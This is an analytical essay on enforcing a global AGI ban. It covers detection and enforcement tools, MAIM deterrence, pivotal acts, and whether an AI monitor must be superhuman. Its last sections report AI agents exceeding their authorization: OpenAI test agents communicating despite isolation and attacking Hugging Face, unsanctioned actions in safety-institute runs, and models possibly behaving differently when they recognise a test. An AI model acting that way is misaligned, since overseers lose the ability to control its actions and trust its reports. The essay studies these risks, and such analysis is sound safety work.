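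A hidden cluster of 10,000 older chips without license locks is a harder case, because it could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 28 hours. If the monitor detected the run at once and the owner had 24 hours to admit inspectors, the inspectors would arrive with four hours left. An autonomous strike might be faster, but only if the monitor could recognize the run within a day, which no satellite or electricity meter could do reliably. The resulting model would be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, so a late response would be bad but probably not fatal. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take the same cluster more than three years, so officials would have plenty of time to act once they knew about it.

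The compromise fails if there is little time to act and the chips have no locks. This might happen if a few thousand hidden chips were running a stolen model that was already good at AI research and whose next improvements took only weeks. The monitor would have no reversible way to stop the work, so governments would have to decide within days whether to use force, possibly on evidence from a single informant.

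## The enforcement power the monitor would need

Once a monitor finds an illegal project, somebody has to stop it, and the power needed depends mostly on who runs the project. A company in a cooperating state has a known address and bank account, and its government is willing to send the police. A group that trains models on smuggled chips has tried to hide its location and finances from the authorities. No outside police force has authority over a weak state, but such a state imports its chips and couldn't win a war against the states enforcing the ban. A nuclear-armed state could respond to an attack by destroying cities.

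| Tool | Time to take effect | Can people undo it? | Precedent | Violators it might stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution and seizure | Days for a court order, often years for a verdict | Mostly | US smuggling cases, 2025 | Companies, smugglers |
| Closing cloud accounts | Minutes | Yes | Microsoft, 2025 | Companies |
| Letting chip licenses lapse | Up to one license period | Yes | Stolen tractors, 2022 | Anyone whose chips have working locks |
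| Sanctions | Years | Yes | Iran, North Korea | Weak states that depend on trade |
| Cyber sabotage | Long preparation, then weeks or months | Partly | Stuxnet | Weak states, but mostly by delaying them |
| Physical attack | Hours, once forces are ready | No | Osirak, 1981; Iran, 2025 | Weak states |

### Companies and smugglers

Ordinary law should be enough against a company in a cooperating state. In 1979 a judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb within days of the government's request. A similar order could halt a training run long before a verdict.

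If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider can close the account at once and reopen it if the accusation proves false. But the provider must first decide to act. In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. By the time Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services seven weeks later, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere. A developer could move a partly trained model in the same way, so all the large providers would have to refuse that developer.

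Companies may also have commercial reasons to cooperate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Companies that met its standards could charge governments more and would keep access to markets closed to other companies. The cartel would enforce a visible difference between military and civilian AI, which is a more modest aim than preventing AGI. They think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian uses look so alike.

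Prosecutors usually catch smugglers after the chips have moved. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least \$160 million of Nvidia chips over about seven months. That much money would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in a little over two days. Chips that need regular licenses to keep working would be much less useful to a smuggler. Remote locks can have a similar effect. In 2022, after Russian troops took nearly \$5 million worth of machines from a Ukrainian farm equipment dealer to Chechnya, the dealer locked them remotely. But most AI chips in use today have no such lock, so the police would have to find and seize them. If the local government protected the smugglers, the authority would have to deal with that government instead.

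### Weak states

Sanctions rarely work quickly. The United Nations first imposed them on Iran in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred uranium centrifuges. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000, and it accepted strict limits only in 2015. North Korea has carried out five more nuclear tests since the first UN sanctions against it.

A ban on chip sales would be better targeted, because few countries can make a substitute. The MIRI draft would impose one on violators and on states that stay outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would have members stop exporting AI chips and the inputs for making them to such states, and add economic sanctions and visa bans where necessary. States that joined would get help with their security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country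 this way and suppress AI development in any that refused. The export ban would not affect chips that a state already had.

Sabotage could reach those chips. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010 by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by up to two years. In 2013, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka concluded from inspectors' reports that the evidence of damage was inconclusive and that the attack may even have helped Iran.

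Sabotage on that scale would barely slow a training run. If it destroyed 11% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the first day, a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take 131 days instead of 117. If it corrupted the model, the developer would lose only the work done since the last good copy, though that could be a month's work if nobody noticed for a month. Sabotage can interrupt a service more completely. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. Eight days later, the company said it had restored all services.

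Physical attacks have a mixed record too. In June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it expanded its nuclear work and moved much of that work into the secret enrichment program that inspectors missed before 1991.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A monitor that relies on inspections could lose more from losing access than it gains from the delay.

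A data center is easier to destroy than a plant inside a mountain because it stands above ground and stops working if it loses cooling or electricity. A Russian missile hit a Ukrainian government data center early in the 2022 invasion, but officials kept working because they moved their data to cloud services elsewhere in Europe. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon warned of a long recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

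These cases are better evidence about websites and government records than about AI training. A small service can restart on somebody else's computers within hours or days, but few places have 100,000 spare AI chips. A developer who lost that many might be unable to replace them if the authority controlled new production. An attack on a weak state's only large cluster could therefore delay its AI training for years, but a state that still had a supplier could start again as soon as it had another building.

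### Nuclear-armed states

None of these tools would reliably stop a nuclear-armed state determined to continue. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade such a state. He also doubts that AGI would make it possible to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Nobody could test the attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its computers from outside networks. Fearon may be wrong about what a superintelligence could do, but a government that relied on one to disarm a rival would risk nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

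Nuclear weapons don't deter every limited attack, however. Ukraine damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers with drones in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A state might therefore sabotage or bomb a rival's data center without starting a nuclear war. But it could not be sure of that beforehand, and the rival might value the data center more than a few aircraft.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

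In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think powerful states will threaten each other's AI projects in this way. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

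The argument begins with a state that is about to have the only superintelligence. If the state keeps control of it, the state might quickly invent weapons that could defeat any rival, perhaps including a nuclear-armed one. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other governments lose in both cases and can't trust a promise of peaceful use, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the state expects this, it may decide not to try.

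MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but MAIM depends on prevention instead of retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage, because the project stops anyway.

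Hendrycks and Khoja believe sabotage is possible today because the largest AI data centers are hard to move underground, most labs have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. A state could try to protect its projects, but this would take years, slow its research and alarm its rivals. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

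A state would start with espionage and covert sabotage. If these didn't work, it could move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain these steps to each other in advance, keep their projects open to inspection and avoid protecting them so well that sabotage becomes impossible. They also suggest building data centers far from cities. Because threats between states would not deter terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping chips away from them through penalties for smuggling and chips that can disable themselves.

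David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique and later helped to draft its treaty, gives seven conditions for this kind of deterrence:

1. Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. The other side can see when somebody crosses it.
3. Both sides know where the line is.
4. The state making the threat can carry it out.
5. That state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the expected gain.
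7. The other side takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets the conditions about red lines. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer could keep advancing in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Claude's role in Anthropic's research, for example, has grown without any single day being an obvious time to intervene. If full automation then led to superintelligence within weeks, a rival that waited for full automation would be too late. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit.

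Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the last stage taking months or years, which would leave time for sabotage. They also argue that red lines can work even if they are vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Governments could make the line clearer through regular talks, or agree on an earlier one once they had inspections.

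Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would force rivals to accept inspectors. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it couldn't detect without those inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and add inspections later, which answers the objection only if spies can see enough in the meantime.

Critics at RAND, an American research organization, argue that the threat would not be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr repeats their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr and his colleagues also argue that a state has little to lose by continuing its AI program, since giving it up voluntarily would hurt the state about as much as losing it to sabotage.

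A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $G$ be the gain from building superintelligence first, and $L$ the extra loss a state suffers if it tries and fails, compared with never trying. If sabotage stops the project with probability $q$, a state that cares only about the average result will be deterred when

$$q>\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the loss $L$ is zero, as the RAND argument suggests, only sabotage that is certain to work will deter a state. If the loss equals the gain, sabotage must work more than half the time. Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a project. He reports that in the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped either. To raise $L$, a state would have to threaten targets beyond the project, which Abecassis thinks would be much more likely to lead to war.

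Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. This is a weaker claim than the word "assured" suggests, because the race would continue, though a slower and more cautious race might still be worth having.

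Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and either could attack because of a misunderstanding. A state might also rush to build superintelligence before the other was ready to strike. The RAND critics call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them.

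The two sides disagree about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Like Oscar Delaney, Wildeford doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that either superpower could get a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn those months into a permanent advantage. Mazarr expects progress to come in many uneven steps, none of which would justify an attack by itself. MAIM seems to require a leap large enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to interrupt.

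Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, then hide, disperse and fortify their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These plans might make war less likely, but a global monitor would have trouble finding dispersed and hidden data centers. A government can't easily fortify its AI projects against foreign attack while keeping them open to foreign enforcement.

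### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, and the Security Council may authorize force against a threat to peace. Many lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an armed attack, and an AGI project might be years from harming anyone.

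Israel claimed self-defense after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The legal status of cyber sabotage is less certain, though a group of legal experts invited by NATO agreed that an operation like Stuxnet counts as a use of force. If a strike on a data center would be illegal, publicly threatening one is probably illegal too, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on threats.

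The Security Council could in principle declare AGI development a threat to peace and authorize members to stop it. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain, all nuclear-armed) can veto it. They can do so even when the resolution concerns their own conduct, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each block the Council from authorizing force against them. The Council also passed no resolution against the American strikes on Iran in 2025, which the United States called self-defense.

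A treaty could fill part of this gap, because a state can consent in advance to inspections, chip seizures or even the destruction of an illegal data center on its own territory. But the state might try to withdraw its consent when an attack was imminent, and lawyers would disagree about whether it could. States outside the treaty would not have consented, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties when they conflict.

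This matters for the MIRI draft's Protective Actions, which members could also take against a non-member. The draft's supporters would have to get the Security Council's approval, stretch the meaning of self-defense or accept that they might be breaking the law. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council condemnation, so they would face few legal consequences if they agreed. If one of them was the violator, it could also block action by the treaty's own Council, which helps explain why the draft lets a single member act first.

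### An agreed monitor or an imposed one

A monitor set up by agreement would get much of its information from the states it watched. They would declare their chips, admit inspectors and accept license locks. A monitor that its builder imposed on the world would at first have none of this help. It would have to find every cluster from satellites, stolen records and informants, then stop each one despite resistance, so it would need to be much better at detection and much more powerful.

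Imposing a monitor has the advantage that nobody has to agree to it. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international agency to control all dangerous nuclear work, with no country able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to force the Soviets to accept, but the American government did not try it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

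Some people hope that the first developer of a safe AGI would use it to shut down every other project. The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized this plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agreed that a rival project might eventually cause human extinction, but he didn't think the first successful developer should respond by attacking everyone else's hardware.

Critch worried most about the years before the attack. A company planning one would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Outsiders would stop trusting the company, and employees would suspect each other of disloyalty. Former employees would talk, and rival companies would learn that someone intended to break into their systems or destroy their equipment. Those rivals would then race harder and take more risks. Once the company had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could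 interfere, even if the AI was not ready.

Critch also thought the plan was mistaken because the company would probably build AI with alarming abilities before it built AGI, and could show them to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help to regulate AI. He wanted humanity to have tools for disabling dangerous hardware, such as electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics without a nuclear explosion, but he did not want AGI companies to hold them. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that many people and institutions could bring about the same change together, with less extreme risks.

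People who favor a pivotal act reply that governments have had plenty of warning about other dangers and done little. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous is still legal in much of the world, even though people understand plagues much better than AI. They argue that a company acting alone might therefore be far more likely to succeed than governments, even after its rivals reacted. Critch's critics estimated neither probability, and Critch based his own predictions about distrust on experience rather than studies.

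The larger problem with the company's plan is that if it destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and start to rebuild the factories. To keep the ban in force, the company would have to defeat their armies or persuade them to submit, and an AI able to do that safely might be as hard to build as the superintelligence everyone was trying to avoid. Under MAIM, a government that learned of the plan would also see it as a bid for world domination and have a reason to sabotage the company before it finished.

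A national government that built an imposed monitor would have more legitimacy at home and a better chance of surviving the reaction, but its rivals would have the same reason to interfere. Perhaps it could prevent interference by keeping the monitor secret until the last moment. It would then have to hide an AGI project from foreign intelligence agencies, and the monitor is meant to make hiding such projects impossible.

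*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's technical governance team, favors first building an international "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI, and using it later for a coordinated halt. A monitor set up by such an agreement could stop companies and most smaller states, but it would stop the strongest states only while they still wanted to remain in the agreement.

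A monitor that could coerce every state, including the nuclear-armed ones, would be the strongest power in the world. Whoever controlled it would effectively govern everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, the monitor itself would govern. A weaker monitor would leave the United States, China and perhaps a few others free to ignore it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has included a similar compromise for decades, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but prohibits them for other members.

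Chip licenses might ease this dilemma a little. If every large cluster in both countries needed a new license each week, signed by both the American and Chinese governments, either government could stop all the chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. Neither would need to bomb the other, and a government that left the agreement would lose its licensed chips until its engineers broke the locks or its factories replaced the chips. The arrangement would fail if one side had secretly kept 100,000 chips without locks, because that side could refuse to sign and carry on alone.

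## Whether the monitor must itself be a superhuman general AI

People want a global monitor because nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe. If stopping every AGI project required a superhuman general AI, the plan would depend on building what it forbids. The builders would have to finish the monitor before anyone else built a dangerous AI, and it would have to be safe the first time they switched it on. But if they could do that, they would know how to build a safe superhuman AI, which would remove much of the reason for the ban.

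This circularity is a problem only if the monitor must itself be a superhuman general AI. Writers disagree about whether it must, partly because they have different monitoring tasks in mind.

### A supervisor smarter than everyone it watches

Goertzel accepts that his AI Nanny must be smarter than people. He tries to resolve the circularity of building a superhuman AI to stop others from building one by arguing that a mildly superhuman AI would be much easier to make safe than one that keeps rewriting itself. Nobody knows how to preserve an AI's goals through many rounds of radical self-improvement, and he thinks people can never be sure what something massively smarter than themselves will do. The Nanny wouldn't change itself much, so he considers building it "merely" a very difficult engineering problem. In 2011 he thought people could do it in a couple of decades if they tried hard enough.

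Goertzel saw no reason for the Nanny to abandon its goals and become a dictator, because he thought power corrupts people for psychological reasons that needn't apply to other intelligent systems. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would seek resources and power, much as people do. Goertzel replied that this applies to an AI competing with others about as strong as itself, and the Nanny would have no such rivals. This reply isn't very convincing, because one of the Nanny's goals is to stop rivals from appearing, and more power would help with that.

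Goertzel's comparison of the Nanny to a person supervising chimps relies on two advantages that a monitor might lack. The person can see the whole room, while the monitor can't see into a hidden data center. The chimps also have no AI, but a hidden project today could use AI models to plan its work and its cover story, so the monitor would need to be well ahead of those models, not just of unaided people. One commenter on the article expected several groups to reach human-level AI at about the same time, in which case the Nanny might not be the strongest.

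In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that a safe AI Nanny would need solutions to most of the same problems as a fully safe AI. For example, one of Goertzel's goals for the Nanny is to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them, so it would have to understand what billions of people want. Its designers would have to give it the right goals, and it would have to accept correction if those goals turned out to be wrong. All of this would have to work before the Nanny took control of the robots. Limiting its self-improvement would remove only the problem of keeping its goals stable while it rewrote itself.

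The objection is much weaker against a monitor that only looks for illegal clusters and reports them. Such a monitor wouldn't have to know what people want done about disease or poverty. It would still have to report honestly, but if its goals were slightly wrong, it would probably produce bad reports rather than govern the world badly.

### Police without general intelligence

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, agrees that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. He assumes that nobody can build a safe AI that improves itself. He also thinks that only a powerful AI could watch the whole world, so AGI must both exist and not exist. He looks for a way around this contradiction in three kinds of AI that only partly count as AGI:

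- an AI that extends a person's own mind and doesn't act separately
- a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer
- a narrow AI, which gets its power from large amounts of data and other resources instead of general intelligence

A companion paper, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, explores using a copied human mind as the monitor. Such a mind should be less dangerous than an artificial one because it would be more like people. But nobody can copy a human mind today, and power might corrupt a copied person, though Goertzel thought it would not corrupt a machine.

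*Narrow AI Nanny* therefore concentrates on narrow AI. Its best precedent is the electromechanical machine that helped the Allies break the German Enigma code in the Second World War. The machine had no general intelligence, but it gave the Allies a huge information advantage. They could tell they were ahead because the Germans didn't switch to harder codes.

Turchin imagines an "AI Police" that would identify every laboratory and researcher able to do dangerous AI work, and have monitoring software in every such research center. It would look for early signs of illegal projects. He cites New Orleans, where the police used Palantir's software to identify potential criminals from their social network activity and then watched them more closely. The AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but with complete coverage. That would be hard, since satellites and electricity records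 can't reliably reveal even a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

Somebody would also have to install this system in every country. In Turchin's scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, takes over the world, and sets up the AI Police. He doesn't recommend this and warns that it could start a world war or produce a totalitarian world government. He would much prefer a peaceful United Nations committee, which he thinks would also need AI Police.

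The systems Turchin suggests for the takeover may not be narrow AI. One would turn any real-world situation into a game so that another program could work out how to win it. This sounds a lot like general intelligence, and he concedes that a perfect model of the world is unlikely without AGI. He also expects any decisive advantage to last no more than a year. His case for narrow AI is therefore much stronger for policing countries that have accepted the monitor than for forcing it on those that haven't.

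### Whether a weak AI could stop everyone else

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could prevent others from building a dangerous one. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the leading developer holds back, others will catch up. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer is able to destroy the world, five more will be.
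2. Somebody must therefore do something that stops all the others. His example is destroying every GPU (the type of chip most AI runs on), which he calls a mild overestimate of what it would take.
3. People can't do this now, because the developers who don't want to be stopped are about as capable as they are.
4. An AI that could do it must therefore be able to do things that its makers couldn't work out for themselves.
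5. Such an AI is not safe just because it is weak. It resembles a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the conditions that keep it stable.

Yudkowsky concludes, "There are no pivotal weak acts." He argues that an AI weak enough to be safe couldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He also argues that nobody could train an AI on a thousand failed attempts to destroy the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to learn on easier, safer tasks, and both its skill and its good behavior would have to carry over to the real one.

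The third step assumes that developers must be stopped against the will of governments as powerful as anyone opposing them. If the United States and China agreed on a ban, their police and inspectors could shut down most large clusters without a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he writes that restraint by every powerful actor would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both halted worldwide. MIRI's draft agreement, published three years later, tries to bring about that halt. Governments would enforce the ban, so an AI would only have to provide information. His argument is therefore strong against using a weak AI to impose a ban, but much weaker against using one to help governments keep a ban they have agreed to.

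The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that persuading the world not to build powerful AI would be very difficult, but thought the search for a single pivotal act was misguided. In his view, safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unsafe AI could otherwise exploit to grow quickly. He also argued that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was more likely to work, though success would be historically unusual.

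They also disagree about whether people could check an AI's work. Christiano says Yudkowsky seems to think people couldn't verify a powerful AI's proposals for a pivotal act, but he argues that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a monitor reported 10,000 H100s in a particular factory, inspectors could go and look, but if it reported that a country had no hidden clusters, they would have to repeat the whole search to be sure. A very intelligent monitor would therefore be most useful when it raised an alarm, and officials would have to trust it when it reported nothing.

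### How much intelligence each task needs

A monitor would have several jobs, some of which need very little intelligence. The table's judgment of each job is rough because nobody has tested a complete monitor.

| Task | AI it probably needs | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading satellite images | Narrow AI | Clymer's program recognized every data center above 10 MW in a small sample |
| Tracking chips | Ordinary databases, plus 2026 general models to read documents | Epoch AI's staff already search permit databases with AI tools |
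| Checking declared work | Narrow AI for power readings, 2026 general models for code | Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows on one chip |
| Judging research | 2026 general models working with human experts | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, under supervision |
| Spotting a new approach to AI | Probably something beyond 2026 models | No direct test |
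| Outwitting a state's deception | AI about as good as the state's own, plus informants | Secret weapons programs, but none with AI on both sides |
| Coercing a state | Simple software if the state has accepted chip licenses, otherwise possibly a superintelligence | Sabotage and air strikes have mostly delayed weapons programs |

Better data would help more than greater intelligence in reading images and tracking chips. Checking declared work mostly takes arithmetic and comparison, as long as the owner hasn't tampered with the records.

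Judging research is harder. An AI that can do much of an AI company's research can probably recognize most restricted research. But Anthropic's figure covers tasks that staff want the model to complete. A researcher hiding a new training algorithm inside a medical project would be trying to mislead the model. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often current models would miss such work, so human experts would still have to check a sample of the projects the AI approved.

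Small experiments can understate the value of a new approach to AI, as they do for the transformer. To judge the approach properly, a monitor would have to run larger experiments, which are restricted research. A much more intelligent AI might be able to predict the results from theory, but no current system has shown it can do this reliably.

A less intelligent monitor could make up for its limits by flagging every method that isn't on an approved list. A smarter one would save human experts and researchers some time, but it would be necessary only if there were too many new ideas for people to review.

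How intelligent a monitor must be to detect a state's deception depends on the state. The state knows where its chips are and can forge records, while the monitor has data from many countries and probably more computing power. If both use similar AI models, the monitor might catch a careless mistake, such as a fake steel mill that never buys ore, but it would still need an informant to find a computing cluster that left no trace.

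Coercing a state takes the most AI capability if it resists and almost none if it has agreed in advance. A monitor set up by agreement could therefore probably do most of its work with existing AI, while an imposed one would have to be the kind of AI it is meant to prevent.

### Exempting the monitor from its own ban

Even a monitor built from existing models would need many chips. Suppose, for illustration, that it used 1% as much compute to check the world's AI chips as those chips used for their own work. It would then need about 200,000 chips, based on the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten report. If these were all H100s, they could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP in 58 days. The authority's own data centers could then exceed even the highest proposed limit on training, and the authority would be the only organization that nobody else was checking. At 0.1%, the monitor would still have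 20,000 chips.

A monitor mostly has to run a finished model, not train a new one. The authority could therefore put its chips in small groups with only slow connections between them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for other data centers. The chips could then process documents but not train a large model together. American and Chinese inspectors could check these machines as they check everyone else's. The monitor would need an exemption only for the rare jobs that require a large connected cluster.

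The MIRI draft would also allow an existing model to be adapted with up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about 28 hours. This might be enough to teach a model to read customs forms or recognize a common type of false record, though nobody has shown that it would be enough for every part of the job.

Keeping the monitor adequate after the first few years is a harder problem. Turchin describes a dilemma for the world government in his scenario. If it doesn't build more advanced AI, it may fail to foresee new dangers, but if it does, it faces new problems of controlling that AI. Goertzel chose to limit the Nanny's growth and accept the drawbacks. But he gives no figure for how fast is too fast, and a Nanny that could barely improve might not stay ahead of people for long enough.

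Many updates wouldn't make the monitor more intelligent in general. Some would only add a rule for a newly discovered disguise, as Gargiulo and Kulp did for their classifier. Antivirus companies similarly add descriptions of new viruses without building a smarter program each time. An authority could make this kind of update whenever inspectors discovered a new trick. Opponents could prepare too, especially if the monitor used a publicly available model, because they could test false records on their own copy until one passed. The authority would therefore have to keep some of its tests secret.

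The monitor would need more general upgrades if an opponent had much better AI. A working ban would prevent this by freezing everyone else's models too. But a hidden project could still improve its AI by finding better algorithms or training on undeclared chips. The monitor would therefore be most likely to need an upgrade when the ban was failing, which the authority might not know.

One solution would be an exempt research program that kept the monitor slightly ahead of anything a hidden project could build. That program would in effect be an AGI project. Its staff would learn the most advanced methods in the world, and each member state would suspect the others of copying those methods for their own use. If the United States and China ran it together, neither could easily take a secret lead inside the program, but either might leave with what it had learned. They could instead agree to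 upgrade the monitor in small steps and test each one before starting the next. This would be safer, but a hidden project could overtake the monitor while they ran the tests.

### Whether the monitor would stay within its authority

A monitor with enforcement powers would have to do only what its instructions allow. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things their operators had not authorized.

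From July 11 to 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

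The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the true rate in those conditions could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

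These incidents don't show that a purpose-built monitor would behave the same way. The agents were general-purpose systems, and those that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that required hacking. A monitor's designers could train it for a narrower job and give it no means of attacking anything. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also partly good news, because OpenAI found the problem in testing before the public release. None of the cases shows that an AI was trying to take power.

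They still weigh against giving a similar model enforcement powers soon. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its new model within its scope, but had not managed to do so in time for the planned release. The Hugging Face attack is a particular problem for plans to have many copies of an AI check one another. The copies might all make the same mistake, and the July agents communicated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Checkers from different developers would be better, though they might still have learned similar habits from similar data.

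Testing could provide some reassurance, but it would take a long time. If a system exceeded its authority in 8% of cases and handled 1,000 cases a year, it would do so about 80 times a year. Suppose the authority wanted that rate to be below 1 in 10,000. If all test runs go well, the highest rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs. They would therefore need about 30,000 runs without a single violation. Even at 1 in 10,000, a monitor that handled 1,000 cases a year would have a 63% chance of exceeding its authority at least once in ten years. The formula also assumes that the real cases resemble the tests, which would be false if a hostile state were deliberately feeding the monitor unfamiliar evidence or if the AI behaved differently when it recognized a test.

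The makers would also have to decide whether anyone could overrule the monitor. A critic asked Goertzel whether the developers might secretly build in a command that made the Nanny obey only them. He replied that the risk of being captured and tortured for the password would be a good reason not to, and that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret command less likely. But if nobody can overrule the Nanny, nobody can correct a mistake in its design. Goertzel answered "Oops" when asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw just after it was switched on.

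A shared override would be better than either of these. For example, the American and Chinese governments could each have the power to switch the monitor off. Either could do so to cheat, but the other would know at once that something was wrong. This arrangement would be impossible if the monitor had to survive attempts to switch it off, as an imposed one would.

The authority could also keep the intelligent part of the monitor separate from the part that acts. A general model would read the evidence and write reports, but it would have no access to chip licenses, weapons or the internet. A much simpler program would issue the licenses, following rules that people could read in full and test thoroughly. If the model exceeded its instructions, it would do damage mostly through its reports, which might persuade officials to freeze an innocent company's chips or ignore a real violation. Officials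 would therefore need to see the original evidence before acting.

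## Civil liberties and the abuse of a monitoring system

How much freedom people would lose under a monitoring system depends mostly on what it has to watch. Counting chips in large data centers would hardly affect most people, while searching home computers for AGI research would affect almost everyone who owns one.

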